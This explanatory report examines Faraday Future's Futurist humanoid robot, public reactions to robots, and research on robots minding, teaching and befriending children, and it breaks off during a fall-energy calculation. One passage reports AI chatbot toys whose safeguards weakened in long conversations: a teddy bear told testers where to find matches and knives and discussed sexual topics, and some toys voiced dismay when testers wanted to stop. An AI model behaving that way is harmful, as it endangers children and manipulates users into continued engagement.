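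The company has previously reported large numbers of early orders. Before its stock-market debut in 2021, it claimed more than 14,000 reservations for its first car, the FF 91. In February 2022 it announced that an independent committee of its board had found the claim potentially misleading, because customers had paid for only several hundred of them. The robot deposits are a firmer measure because the company said they were paid and nonrefundable. It said the same of more than 11,000 pre-orders for its next vehicle, the FX Super One van, which was still at the pre-production stage in late 2025.

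In 2021 the Beijing office of China's securities regulator fined Jia about 241 million yuan, then roughly $37 million, over false accounts at Leshi, the video-streaming company Jia had founded. The fine is a reason to want outside confirmation of figures from Jia's companies, but it isn't evidence that the robot figures are wrong. The revenue is consistent with Wang's modest estimate.

Jalopnik, a car website, was the harshest critic. It called Faraday Future a "fake company", dismissed its vans as rebadged Chinese ones, and doubted that the robots would work or that anyone should pay for them. Some of this turned out to be wrong, as the company began deliveries within weeks and reporters have since watched a Futurist walk and dance. Jalopnik's other test was whether "actual companies" would use the robots for real work. Shipment totals don't measure that, because a robot standing in a dealer's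 showroom counts the same as one that greets hotel guests every day.

Washenko called the robots the carmaker's "latest pivot" in Engadget in June. The company rejects that word and had presented the robots in February as an addition to the cars. Jia described the two businesses as flywheels that could support each other when one grew slowly. Wang made the same argument to Luo, although the summary of Luo's article called the change "a key pivot".

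By the third quarter, "pivot" described the source of Faraday Future's revenue better than the company's own word, "addition", though "addition" may still describe what its managers intend. Robots brought in about $1.1 million of the $1.15 million total. The company still has plans for cars, but Gasgoo reported that they depend on financing. Managers also asked stockholders to change the company's name from Faraday Future Intelligent Electric to Faraday Future Physical AI Ecosystem. About two-thirds of the votes cast were in favour, but Faraday Future disclosed that the proposal failed because it needed a majority of all voting power, including shares whose owners didn't vote.

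### Learning or promotion

The investor event probably explains why Rao was in New York that weekend, but not why Rao took a robot to a park. A park with children would suit both publicists and engineers.

Data collection has been part of the robot plan from the start. At the February launch, Jon Rettinger, a technology video-maker who joined the executives on stage, said earning money from collected data would be a big part of the business case. The company also listed a "decentralized data factory" in the product range it described there.

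The small number of Futurists in use makes it more plausible that the company wanted data from the park. If a dozen robots each worked three hours a day and their owners shared every recording, they would take 17 days to produce the 611 hours that NVIDIA's researchers used to train SONIC. But customers such as hotels and showrooms may not agree to share recordings. Few of them have many small children on site, so the company has to take a Futurist elsewhere to learn how it interacts with four-year-olds.

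Some evidence also suggests that the outing was promotional. The company needs investors, was about to meet them, and sent a senior executive to operate the robot. The headline of FFR's weekly update on 1 November covers the listing, the investor day and the October sales, but not the park. This omission is only weak evidence, because a headline has little room and engineers rarely announce findings within a week.

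The listing may also matter less than the dates suggest. 凤凰网 reported that FFR plans to expand its robot-rental service, RoboShare, from New York to Boston, Miami and other cities. The company therefore has a continuing reason to show its robots to New Yorkers, and it walked a Futurist down Fifth Avenue in December, more than five weeks after the ceremony.

Internal documents could show more clearly than the timing whether the outing was a test or publicity. Engineers planning a test would normally write down beforehand what they wanted to find out, log the robot's mistakes and change something afterwards. A publicity team would have invited reporters or booked a photographer. If the company did both that afternoon, it would help to know whether the engineers or the publicists decided where the robot went and how long it stayed with each child.

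## How people react to robots in public places

The people filmed in the Brooklyn crowd on 25 October were friendly. Other humanoids have walked through New York since 2025, and researchers elsewhere in the city and abroad have counted and interviewed people who met robots in public, though most of those robots were simpler than the Futurist. Their results, together with opinion polls, help show how much anyone can learn from a friendly reception in a park.

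### Other humanoids in New York

A Unitree G1, a robot much shorter than the Futurist, ran around with a group of children in Brooklyn Bridge Park on 27 March 2026 while bystanders filmed, according to Tahleel (2026) in *‘Excited for the Future or Lowkey Terrified’*. Its operator is unidentified. Tahleel's headline describes the robot chasing the children, but Humanoid Guide's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Draws Crowds in NYC Park* describes the children following the robot. Both could be true if they were playing tag. The difference matters because a child running away from a robot may not have chosen to play with it, unlike a child running after one.

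The humanoid that stopped pedestrians in Manhattan in late October was very probably Faraday Future's. CBS News also reported that a humanoid had strolled and posed for photographs in Brooklyn that weekend, which fits the Futurist's visit to the park. CBS didn't name an operator in its summaries, and the curiosity and concern it mentioned were about the Brooklyn outing.

The best account of such a walk is AFP's report from Fifth Avenue on 3 December, published in Japan Today. Jerry Wang accompanied the Futurist, though AFP didn't say who was steering it. The robot got through a lunchtime crowd without bumping into anyone, made a heart shape with its hands, danced a decent Charleston and posed outside a shop. Dozens of people gathered, and many of them filmed it in silence. A hot dog seller was bemused when it stopped in front of his price list, and a man in a suit shook his head. One passer-by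 said the robot had been "staring me down" and called it "freaky".

New Yorkers had seen a similar display 16 months earlier, in the summer of 2025, when a Unitree humanoid called KOID walked down Fifth Avenue, posed for selfies and visited a shoe shop, where employees helped it try on trainers (Nguyen, 2025, *Humanoid robot shocks New Yorkers as it walks in public*). The asset manager KraneShares had sent out the remote-controlled robot to advertise a robotics fund, according to NDTV's *Hot Dogs, Selfies, Sneakers* (2025). A Brooklyn doctor used another Unitree robot to publicise a vein clinic, and it too amazed onlookers, according to NYU Tandon's *Robots in our midst*. A humanoid can evidently draw a crowd for almost any business, so a crowd around the Futurist doesn't show that people were interested in a robot babysitter.

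### The bins of Astor Place

*Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Fischer and Ju, 2025) describes a much more careful study of a much plainer robot, a rubbish bin on a motorised base. In autumn 2022, two of these bins moved around Astor Place, a busy Manhattan plaza, for about ten hours over two weeks. Each had a 360-degree camera on its rim, and the research team put up no signs.

This was a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which people meet a robot that seems autonomous but that a researcher secretly controls. Two operators sat near the edge of the seating area and steered the bins with joysticks. According to *SSUP-HRI* (2024), which describes the recordings, they always kept the robots in sight for safety, but hid the controllers or wore sunglasses so that people were less likely to notice where they were looking. A third researcher interviewed people after they met the bins.

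The team identified 274 interactions, about one every two minutes, and interviewed 65 individuals or groups. Many people liked the bins and waved them over, thanked them or suggested adding googly eyes. Nine used words like "weird", "freaky" or "scary", and 14 raised concerns about the cameras.

People also read intentions into accidents. When a bin wobbled on bumpy ground, some took the movement for a "yes". One girl held out her rubbish and took a technical delay for a refusal. When one bin bumped the other to free it, a passer-by asked whether they were fighting. The passer-by on Fifth Avenue who felt stared at may have made the same mistake, since the robot's head always points in some direction. A child in the park could also have felt that the Futurist understood her when Rao had only turned it towards her at the right moment.

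Many people at Astor Place wanted to know who had put the bins there and why. One man asked passers-by who was responsible, heard someone say "I love them", and pulled a bin over. Bu and colleagues assumed from his language that he associated it with surveillance, but they couldn't confirm that from the recording. They found that video showed whether people hugged or kicked a bin but seldom showed why, which is a reason to be careful when interpreting video of smiling visitors in Brooklyn.

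A bin has an obvious purpose and no face, so people may react differently to a humanoid. *Robots in the City* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared humanoids with delivery robots, using 18 images of Seoul streets with one of the two robots or neither. The task was to choose which street in each pair looked safer. Two AI models, each simulating 500 people, rated streets without robots safest, followed by those with the delivery robot and then those with the humanoid. The 25 real people who did the task chose the humanoid over the delivery robot far more often than the models did. The simulated answers are therefore a poor guide to how people feel about humanoids, and 25 people looking at pictures are too few to settle the question.

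### Children who block or hit robots

Children in a Japanese shopping centre insulted a robot, repeatedly blocked its path and sometimes kicked and punched it. Over 13 days, researchers interviewed 23 of the children who had behaved worst. Most said they were curious about how the robot would react or enjoyed abusing it, and most considered it human-like. About half believed it could perceive what they were doing.

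That result counts against the expectation that people will treat a robot kindly because it has a human shape. The researchers chose children who had already been abusive, so the 23 interviews explain the behaviour of such children but can't show how common it is.

Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024), in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse*, review engineers' attempts to stop robot abuse. Making the robot seem pitiable or having it use polite or emotional words did little. Sending it to a busier spot reduced the abuse but interrupted its work. Other researchers had found that the abuse escalates gradually and becomes very hard to stop once several children join in.

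Nishiwaki and colleagues therefore tested whether a robot could discourage a single child early on. In a laboratory experiment, the robot responded with one of three kinds of anger when children blocked it. Children got in its way less often when it shouted and waved an arm, but not when it showed quiet anger or scolded them. A robot that has to shout at children to make them move would be hard to sell as a babysitter, and the researchers acknowledge that some people may object to robots expressing anger at all.

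Adults also misbehave around robots. In an experiment described in *Too good to be true* (2024), a small humanoid called Nao offered people free cookies. Twenty-one people stole cookies from it and nine touched it uninvited, including eight who repeatedly pressed its power button. Nobody did anything similar when a human made the offer. The robot told people to stop, but most found this funny and carried on until the experimenters stepped in.

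The Futurist's handlers and a chief technology officer were with it in Brooklyn, and their presence is a strong deterrent to hitting an expensive robot. Even if no child hit it that afternoon, children might behave differently in a playroom with no adult present. Nishiwaki and colleagues point out that a person can supervise a robot to prevent abuse, but the robot then saves much less labour.

### Who stops and who keeps walking

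Where people can choose whether to stop, the crowd around a robot is likely to be more enthusiastic than passers-by in general, because people who like the robot are more inclined to walk over. In an invented example, 1,000 people pass a humanoid, of whom 200 are delighted, 500 indifferent and 300 uneasy. If half of the delighted people walk over, along with one in 20 of the indifferent and one in 100 of the uneasy, the crowd will contain 128 people. About 78% of them will be delighted, compared with 20% of all passers-by.

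Many people walk past robots in public without stopping. For much of the field study in *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), most passers-by didn't notice the robot. Of those who did, most stared without slowing down, while a smaller number came closer or took photographs. Some looked around as if searching for something, then left. A life-sized humanoid is surely harder to miss, but a reporter standing next to it will still meet few of the people who walk past.

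A robot can attract attention without reliably increasing sales. *From Metrics to Meaning* (2026) describes a 12-day experiment that compared a shop without a robot, with one, and with one plus an added display fixture. The robot made passers-by more likely to stop, especially with the fixture. However, the people who stopped were less likely to enter the shop or buy anything, and purchases per passer-by didn't change reliably. In interviews, staff said the robot often attracted children, whose families had little immediate intention of buying expensive goods. They also said shop assistants held back when customers were busy with the robot.

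The shop isn't a perfect comparison, because Faraday Future wants to sell the robot itself. But children presumably drew some parents towards the Futurist too, and very few families can spend $89,900 on impulse. The company could learn more about demand by recording how many people asked for a price or a home trial than by counting photographs.

Cameras and notices also affect behaviour. *Behavioral assessment of a humanoid robot when attracting pedestrians in a mall* (2021) describes a 2019 experiment in a Japanese shopping centre, where researchers displayed a notice about the experiment and the video recording. They suspected that the notice made some people give up after starting to interact with the robot. Leaving out the notice avoids this problem but means recording people without their knowledge. Friends filming on their phones can have the opposite effect and encourage a person to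 join in, for example by dancing.

People pay attention to a robot partly because it is new to them, and that reason disappears with use. Familiarity was already changing behaviour at Astor Place, where a woman who had met the bins before confidently demonstrated one to a newcomer. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Bremers and colleagues, 2024) notes that relatively few long-term studies exist. The paper itself draws on 20 hours with the bins in Manhattan and Brooklyn, a total that a robot looking after a child for three hours every weekday would pass in its second week.

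### The 55% with misgivings

Polls avoid some of these problems because they also include people who would have avoided the robot. AFP's Fifth Avenue story said that "some 55 percent of Americans have misgivings about AI" but didn't name a poll. The French version, Noovo Info's *Un robot humanoïde dopé à l'IA tente de séduire des New-Yorkais sceptiques* (2026), attributes the figure only to "opinion surveys".

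The most relevant evidence is a poll on AI in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 March 2026. Pollsters asked 1,397 US adults whether AI would "do more good than harm or do more harm than good" in their own daily lives (sample size from The Decoder, *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*). Of these, 55% answered more harm and 34% more good. A year earlier, 44% expected more harm and 38% more good (Quinnipiac University, 2025).

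AFP may instead have used a YouGov (2026) poll of 1,099 adult citizens, conducted from 31 March to 2 April. Respondents could choose several words for how they felt about advances in AI, and 54% chose "cautious" and 47% "concerned". "Misgivings" arguably describes caution better than it describes an expectation of harm, but Quinnipiac's figure matches AFP's exactly and received more press attention.

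Whether most Americans have "misgivings" about AI can depend on how the question is asked. When Gallup (2026) offered the answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 52% chose it and 39% said AI does more harm. Gallup also asked about society in general rather than daily life, so the middle option may not explain the whole difference.

These figures don't measure opinions of robots. A person who dislikes AI because of its effect on jobs or schoolwork may still enjoy watching a humanoid dance, and someone who uses a chatbot every day may refuse to leave a toddler with a robot.

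### Robots in shops and homes

In polls, people's comfort with robots depends heavily on where the robots would work. Most people in a survey by Breakwater Strategy and YouGov said they would be comfortable with robots in a grocery shop's stock room or loading dock, but only 39% felt the same about robots at self-checkout, Semafor reported. The jobs Wang proposes in bars and at hotel desks would put the Futurist in front of customers, where acceptance seems to be lower.

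After the CES technology show in January 2025, YouGov found that 38% of American adults were interested in a robot to help with household tasks. Interest was 52% among people aged 18 to 34 and 26% among those aged 55 and over. Cleaning floors was the most popular task, at 93%, presumably of those who wanted a robot. Caring for children or elderly people was less popular.

People show less interest when asked about buying a robot. From 1 to 6 August 2025, Verasight asked 1,000 US adults how likely they were to buy "a robot assistant like Optimus", Tesla's humanoid. In Verasight's *Buying an Optimus-like robot assistant remains unlikely*, 73% said they were unlikely to, including 50% who said they were extremely unlikely, and 11% said they were likely to. The margin of error was 3.2 percentage points. Opinions of Tesla may have influenced some answers, and people are poor judges of whether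 they will want a product they have never used. Many people could change their minds if a robot were cheaper and more capable.

Still, 11% would be an enormous market compared with the few Futurists the company has sold so far. Faraday Future only needs enough parents who can afford the robot and would trust it, even if most Americans don't like the idea, and a general poll can't identify those parents.

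### One friendly afternoon

A friendly crowd can show that some children will approach an adult-sized humanoid and some adults will happily pose with it, at least while its handlers are nearby. The company had reason to check this, because a robot that frightened every child would be unsuitable for childcare.

The same afternoon is better evidence of how the Futurist would do in some jobs than in others. A hotel guest may deal with a robot receptionist for two minutes and never see it again, so a pleasant first meeting is a large part of that job. It is a tiny part of babysitting, where the child will get bored, test the rules and eventually refuse to put on a coat. Nobody in the park saw how the Futurist would cope with that.

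Faraday Future could learn much more from its next outing at little extra cost. Someone could count everyone who passes, and an independent interviewer could talk to both people who stop and people who turn away. Returning to the same park every weekend for two months would show whether regular visitors keep stopping. The handlers could also stand further back, still close enough to intervene but far enough away that their presence doesn't make children behave better.

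## What studies show about robots minding, teaching and befriending children

In October, the people walking with Faraday Future's Futurist robot said only that they hoped it would "eventually" work as a babysitter, teacher or companion for children. Neither 星島日報 nor IBTimes UK reported anyone claiming that it could already do these jobs.

The December pitch of the robot as a parenting aide was closer to a sales claim. Homework help through ChatGPT is the only current ability involving children that AFP's report in Japan Today describes. Jerry Wang also told AFP that the next generation "will be growing and living together with robots". That prediction could come true even if the Futurist never looks after children.

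Minding, teaching and befriending children require different abilities. A robot can teach usefully for 20 minutes with an adult in the room, but a robot babysitter has to be reliable when no adult is there. A companion mainly needs the child to like it, and a robot that children like might still be useless in an emergency.

### What a babysitter has to do

A babysitter has to notice danger, step in physically, calm an upset child and call for help. Robots have been able to do part of the last task for years. *The crying shame of robot nannies*, a 2010 article by Sharkey and Sharkey of the University of Sheffield, described childcare robots that companies in Japan and South Korea were already developing. One of them, NEC's PaPeRo, sent pictures of the child to a parent's phone, and the parent could steer it to look for a child who had moved out of sight. Children could also wear ultrasonic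 tags that let the robot locate them. Some robots alerted an adult when a child crossed a preset boundary.

Sharkey and Sharkey pointed out that a parent who has to keep looking at the pictures is still minding the child. The robot frees the parent's time only if it can decide for itself when something is wrong, which takes much more than knowing where the child is. *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2010), a response to their critics, quotes two of them, Ginevra Castellano and Christopher Peters, on the minimum a parent would expect. The robot would have to understand what children are doing, how they feel and what they intend to do next, and relate all this to events around them. A child standing on a chair might be reaching for a book or climbing towards an open window, and the robot has to tell which before the child reaches the window.

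Deciding when to step in is harder still, because a robot can intervene too rarely or too often. Sharkey and Sharkey imagined a robot taking matches from a child or standing between the child and a fire. Few parents would object to either, but a robot that can restrain a child can also restrain one who is doing nothing dangerous. They gave the deliberately silly example of a robot that confiscates doughnuts to prevent obesity. A robot that intervened more readily would prevent more accidents but also cause more needless struggles between children and a 55-kilogram machine.

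To soothe a child, a sitter usually has to work out why the child is crying. A child can cry the same way over a lost toy as over a frightening quarrel between parents, but the two call for different responses. Software that classifies facial expressions would label the child "sad" in both cases.

Sharkey and Sharkey wrote in 2010 that experiments with children and robots had been short and mostly under adult supervision, and that an experiment on long-term care by robots would be unethical. Of two large research reviews from 2026, one measured what people learned from robots and the other measured children's social and emotional skills, so neither can show whether a robot kept a child safe. Faraday Future's public material doesn't describe any test of a robot minding, teaching and befriending children without adult supervision.

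### The case against robot nannies

Sharkey and Sharkey did not object to robots as toys, teaching aids or therapeutic tools. They worried about a robot becoming a young child's main carer, particularly for children up to five. They argued that busy parents can already leave a child in front of a television for a while, so a robot nanny would have to allow longer absences to sell. It could do this by keeping the child safe and entertained and, ideally for the seller, by getting the child to bond with it.

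They then argued that children would bond with it. In one study they reviewed, 60 children aged five to thirteen met two robots, Cog and Kismet, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When Kismet failed to speak, children said it was deaf, ill, shy or asleep. The children still treated the robots as possible friends even after the researchers had shown them the machinery.

In another study, preschool children met a robot dog and a stuffed one. When interviewed, about two-thirds credited the robot with mental states, and a similar share said the same of the stuffed dog. But the children mistreated the stuffed dog 184 times and the robot 39 times. What children say about a robot may therefore be a poor guide to how they treat it.

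Sharkey and Sharkey don't think such illusions are always wrong, since a puppeteer also makes children believe in a character without harming anyone. They consider the illusion harmful when it draws a child into a false relationship or leads parents to overestimate what the robot can do. The parents' mistake could hurt a child even if the child saw through the robot at once.

The last part of the argument rests on attachment theory, the study of the lasting bond between an infant and a carer. Infants tend to become securely attached when a carer notices their signals and responds promptly and appropriately. A robot can easily respond promptly, for example by giggling whenever a child pats its head. To respond appropriately, it would have to know whether a baby is hungry, tired or bored, since a rattle helps only with boredom. Sharkey and Sharkey concluded that a child left mostly with a robot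 would at best become insecurely attached to it.

Sharkey and Sharkey's evidence for this is indirect. They cited baby monkeys that clung to the cloth-covered dummies they were raised with but developed abnormally, and children in Romanian orphanages. Both cases involved extreme deprivation. A study of three- to five-year-olds in home-based day care is closer to ordinary babysitting. Children with an attentive carer had levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, similar to those of children at home with their mothers, while children who received less focused attention in groups had higher levels. This suggests that the quality of part-time care matters too, but all the carers were human. Sharkey and Sharkey accepted that occasional use of a robot might be no worse than a few hours of television.

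### The replies

*Interaction Studies* published the article in 2010 (volume 11, issue 2) with replies from roboticists, psychologists and others. According to Sharkey and Sharkey, all the respondents except possibly Tony Belpaeme and Anthony Morse agreed that leaving children entirely to robots would be a bad idea. The disagreement was about whether this would happen and whether lighter use would do harm.

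In *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won’t Do Much Psychological Damage*, Bryson expected companies to sell robots as toys or monitors, with a disclaimer about adult supervision, because none would want to be legally liable for an injured child. Bryson also expected parents to find out for themselves that a robot can keep a child busy, as they had with television, but thought most would still not mistake it for a sitter.

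Faraday Future's conduct fits only half of this prediction. Its written material is cautious about household uses, but Wang and the people in the park were less so. Bryson may have underestimated how far a company could make bold claims in conversation while keeping its disclaimers on its website.

Sharkey and Sharkey accepted that robot nannies might be more likely to enter homes in the way Bryson described than through false claims by manufacturers. Parents might start with good intentions and a strict time limit, then rely on the robot a little more with each upgrade and late meeting, without ever deciding to use a robot as a nanny.

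Petters, Waters and Schönbrodt raised a different objection in *Strange Carers*. They compared a part-time robot carer to a nurse who follows a doctor's plan and calls the doctor when necessary. A child might get used to such a robot and even run to it when upset, but would probably reserve real attachment for the parents. How well the parents cared for the child would then matter more than how well the robot did. The researchers thought that if parents used the robot to avoid their child, the child would eventually notice, and that this would shape the child's later character more than any failing of the robot.

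Petters and colleagues nonetheless had doubts about robots as sole carers, and thought the job would get harder as the child grew. A good carer directs a child's attention, explains how things work, listens to the child's own explanation and improves on it. In 2010 they called these skills almost impossibly abstract to put into software.

The most dated argument in this debate is Sharkey and Sharkey's claim that it would be extremely difficult to find rules a robot could use to adjust its language to a child's understanding. Language models don't need such hand-written rules, and ChatGPT can explain rain to a four-year-old and then to a fourteen-year-old. The objection now has to rest on other parts of the job, such as noticing that a child has stopped listening and working out why.

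The strength of the argument against the Futurist depends mostly on the child's age and how many hours the child spends with the robot. It is a serious objection to leaving a toddler with the robot every working day, but a weak one to an hour of homework with a ten-year-old whose parents are in the next room. "Babysitter" could mean something close to either, and the company hasn't specified an age or a number of hours.

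### Robots as teachers

Teaching has much better evidence, because researchers can test learners afterwards. *Social robots* (de Winter, Dodou and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 78 studies in which some of the 4,819 participants learned from a physical robot and others didn't. It reports each result as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.20 means the average learner in the robot group did better than about 58% of the comparison group, and a *d* of 0.88 raises that to 81%.

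| Comparison | Average *d* |
|---|---|
| Robot against no training | 0.75 |
| Robot against a tablet, laptop or other screen | 0.20 |
| Robot working with a human teacher, against a human teacher | 0.88 |
| Robot alone, against a human teacher | −0.06 |

de Winter and colleagues concluded that robots help as assistants and are "ineffective" as replacements for teachers. The second half of that seems too harsh. A *d* of −0.06 means that people taught by a robot alone scored almost the same as people taught by a human. The 27 comparisons behind the figure varied, but treating them as independent gives a margin of error of roughly −0.2 to 0.1, so a large average disadvantage is unlikely. A family that can't find a tutor might be delighted with a machine that does about as well as one.

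Robots do best at structured, repetitive work such as drills and quizzes, and de Winter and colleagues noted that current ones often can't manage a class or answer an unexpected question. A test at the end of a vocabulary lesson measures only the vocabulary children learned, so the result doesn't mean that a robot could run a classroom.

The 0.88 figure for robot assistants compares learners who had a teacher and a robot with learners who had only a teacher. A second adult or a well-designed quiz on a laptop might have provided some of the same benefit.

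All these averages may be somewhat inflated. The review included studies that didn't assign people to groups at random, and it gave small studies the same weight as large ones. Studies from outside Europe reported an average *d* of 0.53, compared with 0.17 for European ones, and the difference remained after the researchers allowed for the type of comparison. They also had an AI model rate how positively each paper described its robot, and the more enthusiastic papers tended to report larger effects. Good results make authors enthusiastic, but some disappointing results may also have gone unpublished.

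The comparison with a screen matters most for a buyer of the Futurist, because ChatGPT also runs on a tablet. The robots' average advantage of 0.20 is modest, and their bodies may not account for all of it. In three of the four studies where robots beat screens most clearly, the robot also offered more interactive features or better feedback. Other researchers have found that a very sociable robot taught children less well than a plainer one, perhaps because it distracted them.

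Longer trials are rarer but somewhat encouraging. *ELLA* (2026), a paper on a storytelling robot that uses generative AI to support young children's language at home, cites a two-month study in which preschoolers who used a robot improved more at telling stories, retelling them and recognising words than those who used a tablet program. But de Winter and colleagues cite a study of letter learning that found no significant difference between a robot, a tablet and a human teacher.

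Their search for studies ended in September 2024, so it largely missed the newest robots that talk through language models. *A Humanoid Social Robot as a Teaching Assistant in the Classroom* (2025) describes one such robot, which pairs a humanoid body with ChatGPT, as the Futurist does. The robot presented new material to small groups of pupils in an ordinary school. The study aimed to find out whether this was feasible, so it can't establish how much the robot adds to a lesson.

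In another approach, the child teaches the robot. In *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (2025), the robot behaved like a fellow pupil, and the child judged its answers and corrected them. To do this, a child has to think about what the robot has learned and why it went wrong. A robot in this role can make mistakes on purpose, and its unplanned mistakes are less of a problem.

### What trials of screen-based tutors add

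Much larger trials of AI tutors without a body have had conflicting results. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, Google DeepMind (2026) reported on eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with its Gemini tutor. Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than pupils there typically gain in a year, and stronger students gained most. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied courses taught by 30 instructors at an American university. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

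The two trials differed in many ways, so each result could be right for its setting. In Sierra Leone, a teacher decided when and how pupils used the tutor. A student with free access can use the same kind of software to avoid the effort that produces learning, although the fall in grades doesn't by itself prove that this happened. A child alone with a robot and a worksheet may be more like the student with free access.

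These trials are only partly relevant to the Futurist, whose homework help would come from similar software. The university students were adults, the Sierra Leone trial used a different company's model, and neither trial involved a talking robot. The Futurist would also have to understand spoken questions, and speech recognition has often worked poorly for young children. A robot may hold a child's attention for longer, but it may also distract the child from the homework.

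Acceptance by schools is a separate problem. In July 2026 a district in upstate New York paused its plan to use a humanoid AI robot teacher after state officials, teachers and residents objected, according to Associated Press' *New York school pauses plan to deploy humanlike AI robot teacher* (2026). Marcelo's *An Upstate New York school district bought a $60K robot teacher* (2026) put the price at $60,000, about two-thirds of the Futurist's. The headline also compared the robot to a sex doll, an objection unrelated to how well it teaches.

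### Children who make friends with robots

In one of the best-known experiments on companionship, described in *Socialization between toddlers and robots at an early childhood education center* (2007), Tanaka, Cicourel and Movellan placed a small humanoid called QRIO among children no older than two. Over 45 sessions in about five months, the toddlers came to treat it more like another child than a toy. Sharkey and Sharkey recount that the children looked after it and hugged it, and touched it more than they touched a teddy bear or a robot that didn't move.

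The quality of children's interaction with QRIO improved over the first 27 sessions. It fell quickly when the researchers made the robot behave predictably for the next 15, then recovered in the last three, when QRIO had its full range of behaviour again. If the Futurist has only a fixed set of songs and dances, it could delight children in a park but bore the same children within weeks.

Bryson had the opposite worry, that some children might come to prefer robots because people are less predictable. Both could be right, since a child may tire of a robot that always does the same dance and still like one that never loses its temper.

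Older children can also feel that they owe a robot fair treatment. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 each spent about 15 minutes with a humanoid called Robovie. An adult then interrupted a game and sent the robot to a closet while it protested that this was unfair. In interviews afterwards, most children thought Robovie had feelings and could be their friend, and a little over half thought it was wrong to put it in the closet. But most saw nothing wrong with buying and selling it, and the 15-year-olds were less inclined than the younger children to treat it as a social being.

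Children may also defer to robots. In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Vollmer, Read and colleagues asked 43 children aged seven to nine to pick out lines of matching length. The children were right 87% of the time when alone. When three small robots gave wrong answers aloud, the children's accuracy fell to 75%, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots'. Adults in a similar test didn't follow the robots.

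Despite the fall of 12 percentage points, the children still usually trusted their own eyes. They also faced three robots that agreed with one another, whereas a family would probably have one. But deference could matter more with homework than it did in the laboratory, because a seven-year-old who asks a robot when the Romans left Britain can't check the answer by looking, as the children could with the lines.

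### The operator behind the curtain

Hidden operators controlled Robovie, though the children thought they were talking to the robot itself. This is the Wizard-of-Oz method, which the researchers at Astor Place also used with their rubbish bins. The operator usually watches through a camera, listens through a microphone and chooses what the robot says or does next, often from a prepared list. Participants learn about the operator afterwards, if at all. The method lets researchers study how people would respond to a capable robot before anyone has built one.

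Having a person operate the robot is a reasonable way to find out whether a child would confide in a robot that seems to understand. It can't show that a robot would understand, because the operator does the understanding. The operator can understand a mumbled sentence, notice that a child is close to tears, and wait a moment before replying. If an autonomous robot misheard one sentence in five (an invented figure), a child who spoke 30 sentences to it would get about six odd replies. Those replies might end the kind of friendship that Kahn and colleagues observed.

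Using a human operator can also bias results against the robot. De Winter and colleagues describe a Dutch experiment in which an assistant controlled the robot in real time and its replies were rather slow. Learners did no better with the robot than without it. Autonomous software that replied quickly might have done better.

When robots fail to detect people, researchers often have a hidden person operate them. De Winter and colleagues included such studies in their averages, so some of the benefit they measured came from robots that relied on a person's hearing and judgement. QRIO's own software controlled most of its behaviour, but a person sent it occasional commands.

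Hong Rao steered the robot in Brooklyn by remote control. This wasn't a formal experiment, and nobody has reported that Rao hid the remote, but for a child who didn't notice it, the effect was much the same as in an experiment with a hidden operator. A video of a smiling child would be evidence that children enjoy attention from a humanoid, but a family that bought the robot wouldn't have Rao to operate it.

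### Newer results on companionship

The most recent review is less encouraging about robot friends than the early experiments were. In *Meta-Analyzing the Impacts of Social Robots on Children’s Social and Emotional Development*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined 66 studies with 3,468 participants. Across all the robots' roles, the average benefit to social and emotional skills was small to moderate, with a Hedges' *g* of 0.32 (nearly the same measure as Cohen's *d*).

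For robots acting as peers or companions, the average was almost identical, at 0.317, but the margin of error ran from just below zero to 0.654. The benefit may also differ between groups of children. Those with special needs, such as autism, gained 0.454 from robot companions, while typically developing children gained only 0.066, with a margin of error that includes both considerable harm and considerable benefit. Faraday Future is selling to parents in general, and the review gives no good reason to expect a robot friend to improve social skills for most of their children.

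Robots acting as teachers had almost no effect on these skills, with an average of 0.001. Robot tutors that worked with children individually and adapted to them had an average effect of 0.435. The robot's role was the only feature that made a statistically significant difference. Cartoon-like robots had larger average effects than human-like ones, as did robots with generative AI compared with those without, but chance could explain both differences.

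Most of the results also came from short interactions. Of the 118 that Zhang and colleagues grouped by duration, 90 came from interactions of 90 minutes or less. A robot living with a family would exceed that in its first weekend. In one study they cite, autistic children engaged well with a robot at first, but took part less and behaved more negatively over time.

AI toys may offer a better preview of life with a robot at home, because families already own them and they work without a hidden human operator. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund tested toys with built-in chatbots and found that safeguards could weaken as a conversation went on. One teddy bear, Kumma, told testers where to find matches and knives and discussed sexual topics at length. Its maker, FoloToy, took it off sale after the report. Some toys also expressed dismay when a tester wanted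 to stop playing.

Adult testers found that a toy can behave well for the first ten minutes and badly later, which a short demonstration would miss. They were looking for problems, so their results don't show how often an ordinary child would encounter them.

Even a well-behaved toy might take up time that a child would otherwise spend with people. In NPR's *The Trojan Teddy Bear* (2026), a child-development expert saw real promise in AI toys but also a risk that they would crowd out the human relationships children need most. The size of that risk depends on what the robot replaces. An hour with the Futurist might replace an hour of television or an hour of homework help from a parent.

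## Safety and privacy rules for robots among children

Even a robot that is good company for a child can injure the child by falling over. Some rules on robots cover injuries and others cover recordings, but several of them do not apply to a humanoid that an operator steers through a public park.

### What happens when the power goes off

An emergency stop that cuts the power can make a two-legged robot fall onto whoever is beside it, because the robot stays upright only while its software keeps adjusting its joints. Most other machines become safer without power; a wheeled robot, for example, stops. *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, a draft from the International Organization for Standardization, deals with robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power".

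The energy of a fall is the robot's mass times gravitational acceleration times the distance its centre of mass drops. The Futurist weighs about 55 kg and is 1.73 metres tall. Its centre of mass is assumed here to be 0.95 metres above the ground when it stands and 0.10 metres when it lies flat. The standing figure is about the same proportion of its height as in a person.

- **Drop:** 0.95 m − 0.10 m = 0.85 m
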